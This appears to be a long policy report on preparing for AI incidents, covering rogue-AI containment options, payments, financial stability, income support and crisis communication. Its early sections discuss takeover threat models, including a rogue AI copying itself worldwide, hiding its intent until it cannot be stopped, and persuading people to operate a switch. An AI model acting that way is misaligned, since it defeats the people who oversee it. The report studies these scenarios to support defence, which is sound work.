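A developer can stop a model that runs on its own computers or that people use through accounts it can close. It can't stop an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has a copy. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify such models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

Withdrawing a model's download prevents new copies from that source but leaves existing ones running. Cloud companies could suspend customers who run a dangerous version, but that would not affect someone running it on their own hardware. Responders would therefore have to protect the targets, for example by fixing the software flaw that the model exploits or disconnecting the most exposed systems.

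A developer's pause is fully effective only before it publishes the model's weights, so safety tests that would be useful at any time for a closed model must be done before an open one is released. Open weights have an advantage in a crisis, as Hugging Face found when it could not use leading American models to defend itself. A hospital with its own copy of a capable model can keep using it when a developer or cloud provider shuts down.

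### Last-resort options

A single company or government might be unable to stop a dangerous AI system that has copies all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three responses that the United States could in theory attempt alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Nobody could know in advance whether this would work, because buildings partly shield the computers inside. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

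The second option is to shut down the global internet. It has no central off switch, so shutting it down would require control over many organisations, a large share of them outside the United States. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial equipment. It might slow the AI system's spread but would not remove the system, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

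The third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or try to delete it. This would do less damage, and Vermeer considers it more likely to work, but the tools are speculative. To be effective, they might need as much freedom as the rogue system, which could cause a second loss of control. Gruetzemacher would use them after containment to remove what is left of the system, because they can't immediately cut off its power or network access.

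Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a system that has spread worldwide, so preventing that situation is most important. He also concludes that advance planning with other countries could provide better options, such as rapid local and national shutdowns. He deliberately left out smaller measures like cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimism applies to the very worst cases and has little bearing on Class 0 or most of Class 1.

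### The objection that only prevention counts

Some people think planning a response to a far more capable AI system is pointless. Gruetzemacher blames this view for the shortage of research on incident management, and cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reasoning is roughly that such a system would foresee what people might do and wouldn't reveal itself until they could no longer stop it. A response plan would then provide no protection, and might make things worse by reassuring developers enough to build the system.

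One reply is that most incidents will involve weaker systems. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes the recent hacking incidents as "warning shots" that people could learn from with little harm. These incidents are good evidence that some are manageable, but not that later ones will be. A stronger argument is that a very capable system can malfunction for the same ordinary reasons as any other software, without planning against anyone. Containing a weaker system early may also keep it from becoming harder to stop.

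The second reply is that resilience lets people contain more incidents. Gruetzemacher draws on RAND research into physical and mathematical limits that apply even to a superintelligence. For example, a program cannot turn a power station back on if the switch works only by hand, however intelligent the program is. Engineers could use such limits to close off the reliable routes to a takeover, leaving only routes that might fail or attract attention.

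Suppose a takeover requires five independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success. The whole plan then works about 95 per cent of the time. If security measures lower each chance to 80 per cent, it works about 33 per cent of the time. Gruetzemacher hopes that this uncertainty would also deter a system from trying, although he notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

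The calculation is worthless if the system finds a route that avoids the protected steps. Engineers would need a complete list of routes, and many of the protections would have to exist worldwide. People would remain a weak point, since a system might persuade someone to operate the switch. Gruetzemacher himself does not know which organisation could manage such a project. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that the benefit of success would be large, because the same defences would work against people who used a superintelligence to seize power and against dangerous open-weight models.

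The objection is probably right about a superintelligence facing today's infrastructure, and developers should not treat anyone's response plan as a reason to build one. But it is a poor guide for people who don't develop AI. A hospital manager, for example, can't make an AI model safe, but can limit what the hospital's ordering agent may buy and stock enough medicine to keep treating patients if the agent is switched off.

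## Keeping payments, incomes and essential supplies going

A hospital with enough medicine can manage without its ordering agent, but its staff still need to buy food and get paid.

Economic failure can happen at three speeds. Interrupted payments and deliveries hurt people within hours or days. A market or credit crash does most of its damage over days to months. A lasting loss of jobs, and of the tax revenue from wages, builds up over months or years. The remedies also differ. Stored food can help a household through a few days without deliveries or card payments, but people who lose their jobs need a replacement income, such as unemployment benefit.

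### Buying food when the network is down

When a customer taps a card, the shop's terminal normally sends the payment over a data network to the customer's bank for approval. Sweden now has a fallback for when the network fails. *Offline payments*, a page from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, describes an agreement with banks, card networks and shops that took effect on 1 July 2026. The customer inserts a physical card and enters a PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase, up to a certain amount. The terminal stores the payment and sends it once the connection returns.

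The agreement covers essentials such as food, medicine and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days. If engineers had to keep networks off for five days while they searched for hidden copies of an AI system, people could still buy these essentials.

The fallback reaches most adults with a card from one of seven issuers, but not people who carry only a phone. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*, work on an offline version of Swish, the country's mobile payment service, is still at the investigation stage. Terminals also need power and working software, so an attacker who tampered with the software could stop online and offline payments together. The agreement promises seven days, but that figure is not a measured result. Disconnecting one town's shops for a weekend would test how the fallback works in practice, including how many customers remember their PIN.

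Cash works without a network. Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025), in *Keep calm and carry cash*, found that demand for euro banknotes surged in each of the four crises they studied, including the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. According to Erie News Now's *‘Keep calm and carry cash’*, authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland recommend keeping about €70 to €100 per person at home, enough for around 72 hours, while Sweden recommends at least a week's worth.

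A city of one million people would need €70 million to €100 million in notes to follow the 72-hour advice. Cash machines need power, so banks could not hand out that money during a blackout, and households have to withdraw it beforehand. A family of four would have to set aside €280 to €400, which many poorer families can't do without help.

### Power, food and medicine

The ability to take offline payments for a week is little use to a shop if its power fails after an hour. Planners therefore need to compare how long each reserve lasts, and to check whether each figure comes from a test, a law or just official advice.

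| Reserve | How long | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Offline card payments, Sweden | Up to 7 days | Agreement |
| Cash at home, Netherlands, Austria and Finland | About 72 hours | Official advice |
| Hospital generators, United States | At least 4 hours | Full test every three years |
| Restarting the grid, Great Britain | 60% of demand in 24 hours, all of it in 5 days | Official target for the end of 2026 |
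| Staple foods, Switzerland | About 3 to 4 months | Compulsory stocks |
| Important medicines, Finland | 3 to 10 months, depending on the drug | Compulsory stocks |

The generator figure is the shortest and the only one that comes from a test. American hospitals also have to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but a four-hour generator run can't show whether fuel would arrive on the third day. NYU Langone hospital in New York evacuated more than 300 patients in 2012 after Hurricane Sandy flooded its basement and its backup power failed. In the 2025 blackout, Spanish hospitals kept running on generators, and the grid operator had restored almost all supply by the next morning. Britain's grid target allows up to five days to restore power, so hospitals there should want at least five days of fuel on site.

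Food and medicine stocks last longest because wholesalers can hold them as part of normal business, selling the oldest goods first and replacing them. This avoids most of the waste of a sealed government warehouse. But a national stock of insulin spoils without refrigeration, and a warehouse that relies on AI to find and dispatch goods may be unable to deliver them if the AI is unavailable. A weekly printed list of what is stored where would be a cheap way to help staff find goods without it.

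### Trading halts

Financial panics need different tools, because the immediate problem is what people expect, not what they physically lack. The 7 per cent halt on American stock exchanges is the first of three, all measured from the S&P 500's close on the previous day. If the index closed at 6,000, they would work like this:

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
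| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the day |

The 7 and 13 per cent halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. Exchanges used the 7 per cent halt four times in March 2020, though shares kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced a large expansion of its lending and bond purchases. The halts gave traders time to think, but the Federal Reserve's lending and purchases probably did more to end the panic.

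A badly designed trading halt can make a sell-off worse. China introduced a system in January 2016 that halted trading when shares fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Once shares had fallen 5 per cent, investors rushed to sell before the market closed, and on 7 January trading ended in under half an hour. Regulators suspended the system after four days.

AI could make selling faster and more uniform. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) describes work on simulations of "herding", in which AI trading agents all react the same way and amplify a fall in prices. A fifteen-minute pause in trading may be enough to stop that kind of loop, but it is far too short to find out whether a rumour of a rogue AI system is true, since Hugging Face needed days to learn who had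 attacked it.

### Central-bank lending and deposit guarantees

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone at once. The standard remedy, which dates from the nineteenth century, is for the central bank to lend freely to solvent banks against good collateral, at a rate high enough that they repay when the panic ends. A bank might pledge £100 million of its loans and receive £80 million in cash the same day.

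A bank that may need emergency loans from its central bank has to prepare the collateral in advance. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day. The bank couldn't use the Federal Reserve's lending facility fast enough. The Fed's own review found that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022 and lacked the right collateral and operational arrangements.

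Deposit guarantees work earlier, by removing depositors' reason to join a bank run. Britain now guarantees £120,000 per person at each bank, far more than it guaranteed Northern Rock's customers in 2007, and aims to repay people within seven working days of a bank's failure. The limit in the United States is $250,000, but most of the money deposited at Silicon Valley Bank was above it, and the government had to guarantee every deposit there after the bank failed.

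In Britain and the European Union, deposit guarantees pay out when a bank can't repay customers because of its finances. If an AI incident corrupted a solvent bank's records, the bank might close for three weeks without triggering the guarantee. Customers would need temporary access to money, such as a right to draw £200 a week from another bank, with the government covering any losses. Every bank would also need a recent offline copy of its balances, so that someone could work out who was owed what.

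### What the 2026 stress tests cover

In a bank stress test, a regulator invents a severe downturn, and banks estimate how much they would lose. If a bank starts with capital worth 14 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and the losses cut that by 5 percentage points, the regulator checks whether the remaining 9 per cent is above the required minimum. Such tests support the Bank of England's judgement that British banks could keep lending even if conditions became much worse than expected (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*).

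AI job losses might not resemble past downturns, though. Well-paid office workers have usually been among the safest mortgage customers, so a model built on past defaults could underestimate loan losses if those workers lost their jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank would model an AI shock and consider adding the resulting loan defaults to its stress tests. Breeden's letter confirmed a month later that scenario work was under way.

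The Bank of England's current exercise on private markets includes a fall in AI valuations, and AI turmoil is one option for its next exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that a 2027 test of how firms restore services will include frontier AI. In October, an industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider. In December, the authorities plan to practise coordinating their responses to simultaneous AI incidents.

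The Federal Reserve is at an earlier stage. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said on 16 November that staff had begun to model contingencies, which he called "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". The scenarios range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, as Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*. According to AP, Warsh also described a case in which AI investment disappoints, shares fall and unemployment rises.

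A test of that case would need to cover more than banks' loans. CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) reports a Fed estimate that debt, guarantees and future leases on AI infrastructure could exceed $3 trillion. Guarantees and leases that haven't started may not appear as debts on a company's balance sheet, so a lender could seem safer than it is.

Most of these exercises treat a service outage and a market crash as separate events. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) gives a reason to combine them. It warns that deeper links between AI financing and the rest of the system make several weaknesses more likely to emerge together, and it also points to recent trouble in controlling AI agents. A harder test would simulate a bank losing its cloud provider in the same week that AI shares halve.

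Regulators would also need some authority over the provider. Britain has a regime for overseeing "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. By April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any, although a parliamentary committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

### Income support that starts by itself

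Automatic stabilisers are the usual first defence against a loss of income. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and claim more benefits, which puts money into the economy before politicians have agreed on a response. Governments can add a trigger that raises payments further once an economic indicator passes a set threshold.

The best-known candidate is the Sahm rule. Claudia Sahm, an American economist, proposed it in 2019 as a way to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. The trigger condition is

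average unemployment rate over the past three months − lowest three-month average in the past year ≥ 0.5 percentage points

If the lowest average unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent, payments start at 4.5 per cent. In a labour force of 170 million, that half-point rise means about 850,000 more unemployed people.

The rule fits past American recessions well but has given at least one false alarm. Its indicator passed 0.5 in July 2024, partly because more people were looking for work, and no recession followed that year. The rule also needs survey data for every month. A government shutdown stopped the October 2025 survey, leaving the United States with no unemployment rate for that month, so a law based on the rule has to specify what happens when a month is missing.

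Job losses from AI could fail to trigger the rule in two ways. First, they could build up slowly. If unemployment rose by 0.4 percentage points a year for five years, it would go from 4 to 6 per cent, leaving 3.4 million more people out of work, and the rule would never trigger.

Displacement could also mean fewer hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found such a hiring gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who can't find an office job may stay at university or give up looking, and usually won't count as unemployed in either case. One who works in a café instead counts as employed. Even if unemployment rises enough to trigger more generous benefits, a graduate with no work history generally can't claim American unemployment insurance.

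A better design would add a trigger that compares unemployment with its level three years earlier, and another based on the share of people in their twenties who have a job. A recession can lower that share too, but the government may not need to know the cause to pay people who have no income. More triggers will cause more false alarms, so the first payments should be small and stop automatically if the numbers recover.

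### How quickly relief arrived in 2020

Covid tested how quickly governments could pay almost everyone. Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult on 27 March 2020, and the first transfers arrived about two weeks later. The tax authority had sent 159 million payments by early June, 120 million of them straight into bank accounts. When Congress approved another round in December, transfers began within days. Much of the earlier delay therefore seems to have come from setting up the system.

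How quickly people were paid depended on what the government already knew about them. The tax authority had bank details for people who had recently received refunds, but little information about many of the poorest. In September 2020 it was still writing to about nine million people who hadn't claimed but might have been eligible. It had also sent nearly 1.1 million payments, worth about $1.4 billion, to people who had died. Some recipients threw away prepaid debit cards because the plain envelopes looked like junk mail or a scam. In a joint breakdown, forged official messages would make that problem much worse.

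Unemployment benefits were harder to deliver. Congress added a flat $600 a week because many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's lost wages. By June, little more than half of new claimants were getting their first payment within three weeks. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in unemployment programmes during the pandemic cost $100 billion to $135 billion. AI that can forge identity documents and file claims in bulk could increase those losses in a future crisis.

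Britain's tax authority already received wage data from employers every payday, so its furlough scheme could pay 80 per cent of each person's wages, up to £2,500 a month. Claims opened on 20 April, a month after the announcement, and payments began about a week later. The scheme missed people who had started a job too recently to appear in the records.

Furlough would suit an AI outage that closes businesses for a few weeks, since the jobs will still be there afterwards. It is a poor response to lasting displacement, because it pays employers to keep jobs they may no longer need.

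### What one scheme would cost

Suppose 5 million people lose their jobs to AI and the government pays each of them $600 a week for 26 weeks:

5,000,000 × $600 × 26 = $78 billion

The government loses tax revenue as well as paying the benefit. In 2024, individual income tax and payroll taxes raised about 84 per cent of American federal revenue, though some of that was tax on investments. Corporate income tax raised about 11 per cent.

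Suppose also that the 5 million people had been earning $1,200 a week, and that wages are taxed at 25 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. These rates are invented but plausible. Lost wages come to $156 billion over the 26 weeks. The table shows what happens if profits rise by that amount because AI does the same work for almost nothing, and what happens if they fall by that amount in a crash.

| | Profits rise by $156 billion | Profits fall by $156 billion |
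|---|---|---|
| Cost of benefits | $78 billion | $78 billion |
| Wage tax lost | $39 billion | $39 billion |
| Profit tax | $23 billion gained | $23 billion lost |
| Total to finance | $94 billion | $140 billion |

If profits rise, the government could raise the money by taxing them. Covering $94 billion from the extra profits alone would take another 60 per cent of them. Covering it from all American corporate profits, roughly $2 trillion in half a year, would take about 5 per cent. Taxing profits would work less well for Britain, where much of the profit might belong to foreign companies, as in the government's Transformation Economy scenario.

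If wages and profits both fall, raising taxes would deepen the slump, so the government would have to borrow. The Bank of England noted in its November report that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. To be able to borrow $140 billion in a bad year, a government has to limit its borrowing in the better years before it.

If an AI shutdown has stopped deliveries, generous payments mostly raise the price of whatever is left on the shelves. Officials should get deliveries moving first, or hand out food directly until they resume.

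### Who would pay in the long run

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the problem of raising revenue into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour, so wage taxes raise less and consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Human consumption is then too small a tax base, and governments may have to tax the AI systems directly.

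They treat that direct tax like the catch from a fishery. Taking more today leaves less to grow, so the right rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. This approach is elegant but of little use to a finance minister in the next crisis, because the taxpayers will still be human.

Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), has a more immediate lesson, which is that governments should tax the services people consume as end users, not the investments used to produce other things. Under this principle, a government might tax a subscription to an AI companion but not AI that a drug company uses to find medicines, because taxing that would slow production.

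Some AI companies have proposed taxes on themselves. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that about 3 per cent of the revenue from AI use might go to the government. If the industry earned $200 billion a year, this tax would raise $6 billion, enough to fund the $78 billion scheme for two weeks. It would also apply to business use, which Korinek and Lockwood's principle would exempt. That October, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included taxes on computing, national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and help for displaced workers modelled on an American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

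OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) focuses more on automatic help. It proposes temporary increases in unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash aid that would start once measures of displacement passed set thresholds, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also wants a public wealth fund that pays citizens a share of AI's growth, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

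Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* criticises the fund's "vague mechanisms" and points out that OpenAI asks for subsidies and faster energy construction for AI in the same document. OpenAI's interest doesn't make the idea bad, but the size of the fund is a serious problem. Paying 5 million people $600 a week for a year would cost $156 billion. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would need $3.9 trillion to cover that. If it were invested in AI companies, it would also grow when profits rose and shrink in a crash, when people needed it most.

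American legislators have so far focused more on measuring job losses from AI than on funding support for workers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large employers report jobs lost to AI, including posts they decided not to fill. These reports would provide information the Sahm rule lacks, although an employer can easily attribute a cut to something else. A month earlier, a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff proposed a 32-hour week and a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers.

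| Proposal | Use in a crisis | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic benefit increases (OpenAI) | Quick, if the payment system works | A poor trigger misses people who never got hired |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Small until the fund has grown | Loses value in an AI crash |
| 3% tax on AI revenue (Amodei) | Small | Also taxes productive uses |
| Consumption tax (Korinek and Lockwood) | Slow to introduce | Takes a larger share of poor people's income |
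| Robot tax (Sanders) | Slow to introduce | Nobody agrees on what counts as a robot |
| Reports of unfilled posts (Hawley and Warner) | Could improve triggers | Raises no money |

A common objection to generous benefits is that they discourage work. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that the flat $600 weekly supplement in 2020 meant 76 per cent of eligible workers could receive more from unemployment benefits than they had earned. Yet they found that it had only a small effect on how quickly people took new jobs. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because few jobs were available that spring. If AI displaced office workers while care homes were short of staff, the same benefit might do more harm by discouraging people from filling those vacancies.

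Wage insurance answers part of this objection, because it pays people who go back to work. Someone who used to earn $1,200 a week and takes a job at $800 might receive half the difference, or $200. A small American scheme for older workers who lost their jobs because of trade got people back into work sooner, and one evaluation found that it paid for itself. Wage insurance doesn't help new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

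The hardest problem is deciding whom to pay. Paying only people displaced by AI seems fair and could limit the cost, but someone has to prove that AI was the cause. Under the trade programme, the Labor Department had to investigate each group of workers before it could help them, and it would be even harder to prove that AI was why a company never advertised a job. Paying everyone is faster and requires no such proof, but $600 a week for 260 million American adults would cost $156 billion a week. A practical compromise is to pay anyone whose income has fallen below a set level, without asking why, and to recover the money through the tax system from those who turn out not to have needed it.

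## Keeping public trust and cooperation

To receive a relief payment, people may only have to trust the envelope enough to open it. Most emergency measures need more cooperation than that, and they depend on people believing things they can't check for themselves:

- To leave their savings in the bank, depositors have to believe that the guarantee will pay, and that other depositors believe it too.
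- To put up with five days without card payments, a family has to believe that the shutdown is necessary and will end.
- To delete a payment app or switch off a computer running a dangerous open-weight model, the owner has to believe that the instruction is genuine and that whoever sent it understands the problem.

### Do people panic?

Officials often hold back bad news because they expect people to panic, but sociologists have looked for panic in disasters for decades and found very little. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, concludes that people rarely flee in panic, and that when they do, the flight is usually brief and involves only a handful of people. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes him as saying that he could name only a very few marginal cases of panic from nearly 700 field studies by the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, which he co-founded.

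One of Quarantelli's examples resembles a forged AI warning. A Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who later surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

Reacting too slowly can be more dangerous than panicking. A fire at a Kentucky nightclub killed 165 people in 1977. Most of the audience had queued calmly at the exits, and Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt some urgency sooner. Official messages meant mainly to keep people calm could cause deaths in the same way.

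Bank runs may be an exception. Quarantelli leaves financial panics out of his review. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* says people usually panic only if they face immediate entrapment, the escape routes are closing, flight seems the only way to survive and nobody can help. Bank runs fit these conditions well, since depositors may think that their money is about to be trapped and that they are running out of time to withdraw it. Calm behaviour in fires and earthquakes is therefore weak evidence that depositors would stay calm.

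In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that elites may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, drawing on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States and other cases. They describe the argument as "evocative, not definitive", so it doesn't show how common any of this is. For example, a minister might hide a payment outage to avoid a panic, lose control of the rumours, and then order a much wider shutdown than the incident requires.

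### What Covid showed about trust and compliance

During Covid, people who trusted their government more were more likely to comply with the rules, but the link was weaker than politicians tended to assume. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies, with nearly 1.5 million observations in total. It found a correlation of 0.11 between political trust and compliance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.19. If half of a population trusts the government and half complies, a correlation of 0.11 means that 55.5 per cent of the trusting half complies, compared with 44.5 per cent of the others. That difference of 11 percentage points could matter in an epidemic, but people clearly comply mostly for reasons other than trust.

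Whom people trusted also mattered. Compliance was more closely related to trust in the government (0.12) than to trust in health authorities (0.06), while vaccination was more closely related to trust in health authorities (0.18) than to trust in the government (0.07). Americans who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply, which suggests that trust helps only if the trusted person gives good advice.

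*Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 23,733 people in 23 countries in April and May 2020. In the median of 75 analyses, each extra standard deviation of trust went with 0.173 standard deviations more handwashing, avoiding crowds and self-quarantine. In follow-up surveys, people who started with more trust gave up these precautions more slowly, which would be useful in a long shutdown. But participants reported their own behaviour, and people who trust the government may be more inclined to say they obey it.

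Higher trust is not always linked to greater compliance. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026) reviews 151 studies, of which 63 found no significant link, a mixed one or a negative one. Saechang, Yu and Li (2021), in *Public Trust and Policy Compliance during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, chose to study Thailand because it had contained the early outbreak despite generally low trust in the government. Devine and colleagues note that trust can even lead people to take fewer precautions, because they think the government has the danger under control.

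Trust between ordinary people may matter more than trust in the government. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* compares 177 countries up to September 2021. If the associations between trust and infections are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have reduced infections by 12.9 per cent, while doing the same for trust in other people might have reduced them by 40.3 per cent. That is a big assumption, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways. Official preparedness scores, including the index that had ranked Britain second in the world, were not associated with infection rates.

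### Polls on AI and the people in charge of it

Americans want their government to keep AI under control but mostly don't expect it to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten think the government should prioritise human control of AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. In May, CBS News (2026) found widespread doubt that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

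Public trust in AI companies is no higher. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which hardly anyone thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) found that most voters could not name an AI company they trusted most, although Veleonis is a consultancy that sells advice on public opinion. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

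| Poll | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| CBS News and YouGov, 13–15 May 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Will government policy ensure that AI is used appropriately? | Two thirds: probably or certainly not |
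| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 (The Decoder) | 1,397 US adults | Do the organisations leading AI development represent your interests? | 5% yes, 47% no |
| co/efficient, 2–4 May 2026 (Veleonis) | 1,566 registered voters | Which of eight companies do you trust most to develop AI responsibly? | 59% none or unsure; Google first with 10% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | US adults | How high is the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems? | 73% high |

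The last result is bad for banks, since most people would find a rumour that AI had corrupted a bank's records plausible. But in September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, and thought companies and the government should manage it together.

None of these questions is about what people would do in an emergency. Governments could learn more by asking people whether they would follow a specific instruction, such as not using their bank's app for three days, and who they would trust to give it.

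### A communication plan, step by step

Suppose officials disconnect a data centre at 7 am to contain an AI system. Card payments now work only offline across the region, and people are receiving a forged warning that the government is about to seize their savings.

The plan should first name spokespeople and a deputy for each. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance in COVID-19 Prevention* found that trust in national and local institutions predicted mask wearing and social distancing, while trust in national leaders did not. The head of the deposit insurer should therefore speak about savings, and a senior doctor about medicines. A minister still has to explain the decision to disconnect, because ministers are answerable for it.

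Officials should draft the messages in advance, leave blanks for the details, and have lawyers and banks approve the wording. One for this case might read:

> We disconnected [site] at [time] to stop an AI system that its operator could not control. You can still buy food, medicine and fuel with a card and PIN. The deposit guarantee still protects your savings up to [limit]. We do not yet know whether the system has copied itself. Our next update is at [time].

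A draft correction belongs in the same folder. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one.

The next step is to choose channels that work when others fail. Phone alerts need a mobile network, so the plan should also include battery-powered radios, loudspeaker vans and notices at pharmacies. People should be able to find the same message on two channels that don't share equipment. Digital signatures help newsrooms and banks verify an announcement, but they are little use to someone listening to the radio.

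A rule that people learn beforehand can protect them from some fakes without any technology. Sweden's civil defence leaflet tells every household that if the country is invaded, any report that resistance has ended is false. A government could similarly promise in print that no official will ever tell people to move their savings to a "safe" account. It should avoid promises it may have to break, such as a promise never to close a bank.

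Once the crisis starts, officials should give updates at fixed times, such as 8 am, noon and 6 pm, even if there is no news, because people may take silence as a bad sign. Each update should say what officials know, what they don't know and when they expect to find out: "We are checking 40 sites for copies and expect to finish on Thursday." Han and colleagues found that people trusted governments more if they thought them well organised (0.358), fair (0.249) and clear in their messages (0.230). The survey can't show that these perceptions caused the trust, but there is little risk in aiming for all three.

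The last step is to correct errors. If officials said payments would resume on Wednesday and now expect Friday, they should announce the new date as soon as they know, on every channel that carried the first one, and tell people what to do in the meantime. The US Army did the opposite while destroying its chemical weapons. It said no chemicals could escape, and after several releases it said nobody had been in danger. Clarke reports research showing that many people no longer trust the Army's promises, and worries that they would ignore it in a real emergency.

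### When the experts work for the company at fault

A developer's engineers usually know the most about its model, but the company may face lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation if its engineers say everything they know. Clarke describes a similar conflict after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, when representatives of the plant's operator did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. OpenAI's own finding in the Medicare breach, that its agent had not reached patient records, may well be correct, but many people would discount it because of its source.

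Dividing the work between the company and the government is better than shutting the company out, which would waste the best expertise available. The company's engineers answer questions and hand over their logs, government specialists check what they can, and officials tell the public what has and hasn't been independently confirmed. The company can point out factual mistakes in an official statement but can't veto it.

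The government may also have a conflict of interest, for instance if it bought the model or ignored a warning about it. Somebody independent of both should therefore establish the cause. Engineers will be more candid with an investigator who isn't building a case against them. For this reason, American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits. Victims still need the underlying facts to make a claim, so the protection shouldn't cover the logs.

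Developers have their own reasons to accept this, especially if they are already rehearsing for a public revolt. The IPS Journal opinion piece *Tech's own goal* notes that public opposition after the Fukushima disaster led Germany to close all its nuclear plants.

### Keeping the public's consent for longer

Good communication can sustain public trust in a government for a few days. After that, people will want to know who was responsible, who is paying and whether everyone is making the same sacrifices.

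| Measure | What to set up beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | A permanent body that can seize logs on the first day | Full findings take months or years |
| Compensation | Compulsory insurance and a simple claim form | A large incident could exhaust the fund |
| Fair sharing of hardship | A published rota for outages, with a short list of exemptions | People resent the exemptions |
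| Legislative oversight | A committee whose members can see secret evidence | Members may protect their own party |
| Citizens' panel | A randomly chosen group that ranks which services to restore first | Too slow to convene in a sudden crisis |

Compensation can start sooner than other measures. American nuclear operators were already required to carry liability insurance when Three Mile Island failed, and within days the insurers were paying living expenses to families who had evacuated. AI developers have no equivalent duty. A fund for AI incidents could make small payments immediately and leave fault to be determined later, since a shopkeeper who lost a week's sales can't prove which model caused the outage.

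Sharing hardship fairly is the least expensive way to keep public trust, but one powerful person who is seen to ignore the rules can undermine it. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that the British prime minister's chief adviser had driven about 260 miles during lockdown, and confidence in the government fell quickly in England. Britain's plan for a long electricity shortage is a good model for avoiding resentment. It puts customers into lettered groups and rotates three-hour cuts among them, so anyone can check whose turn it is. The rota should include ministers' homes.

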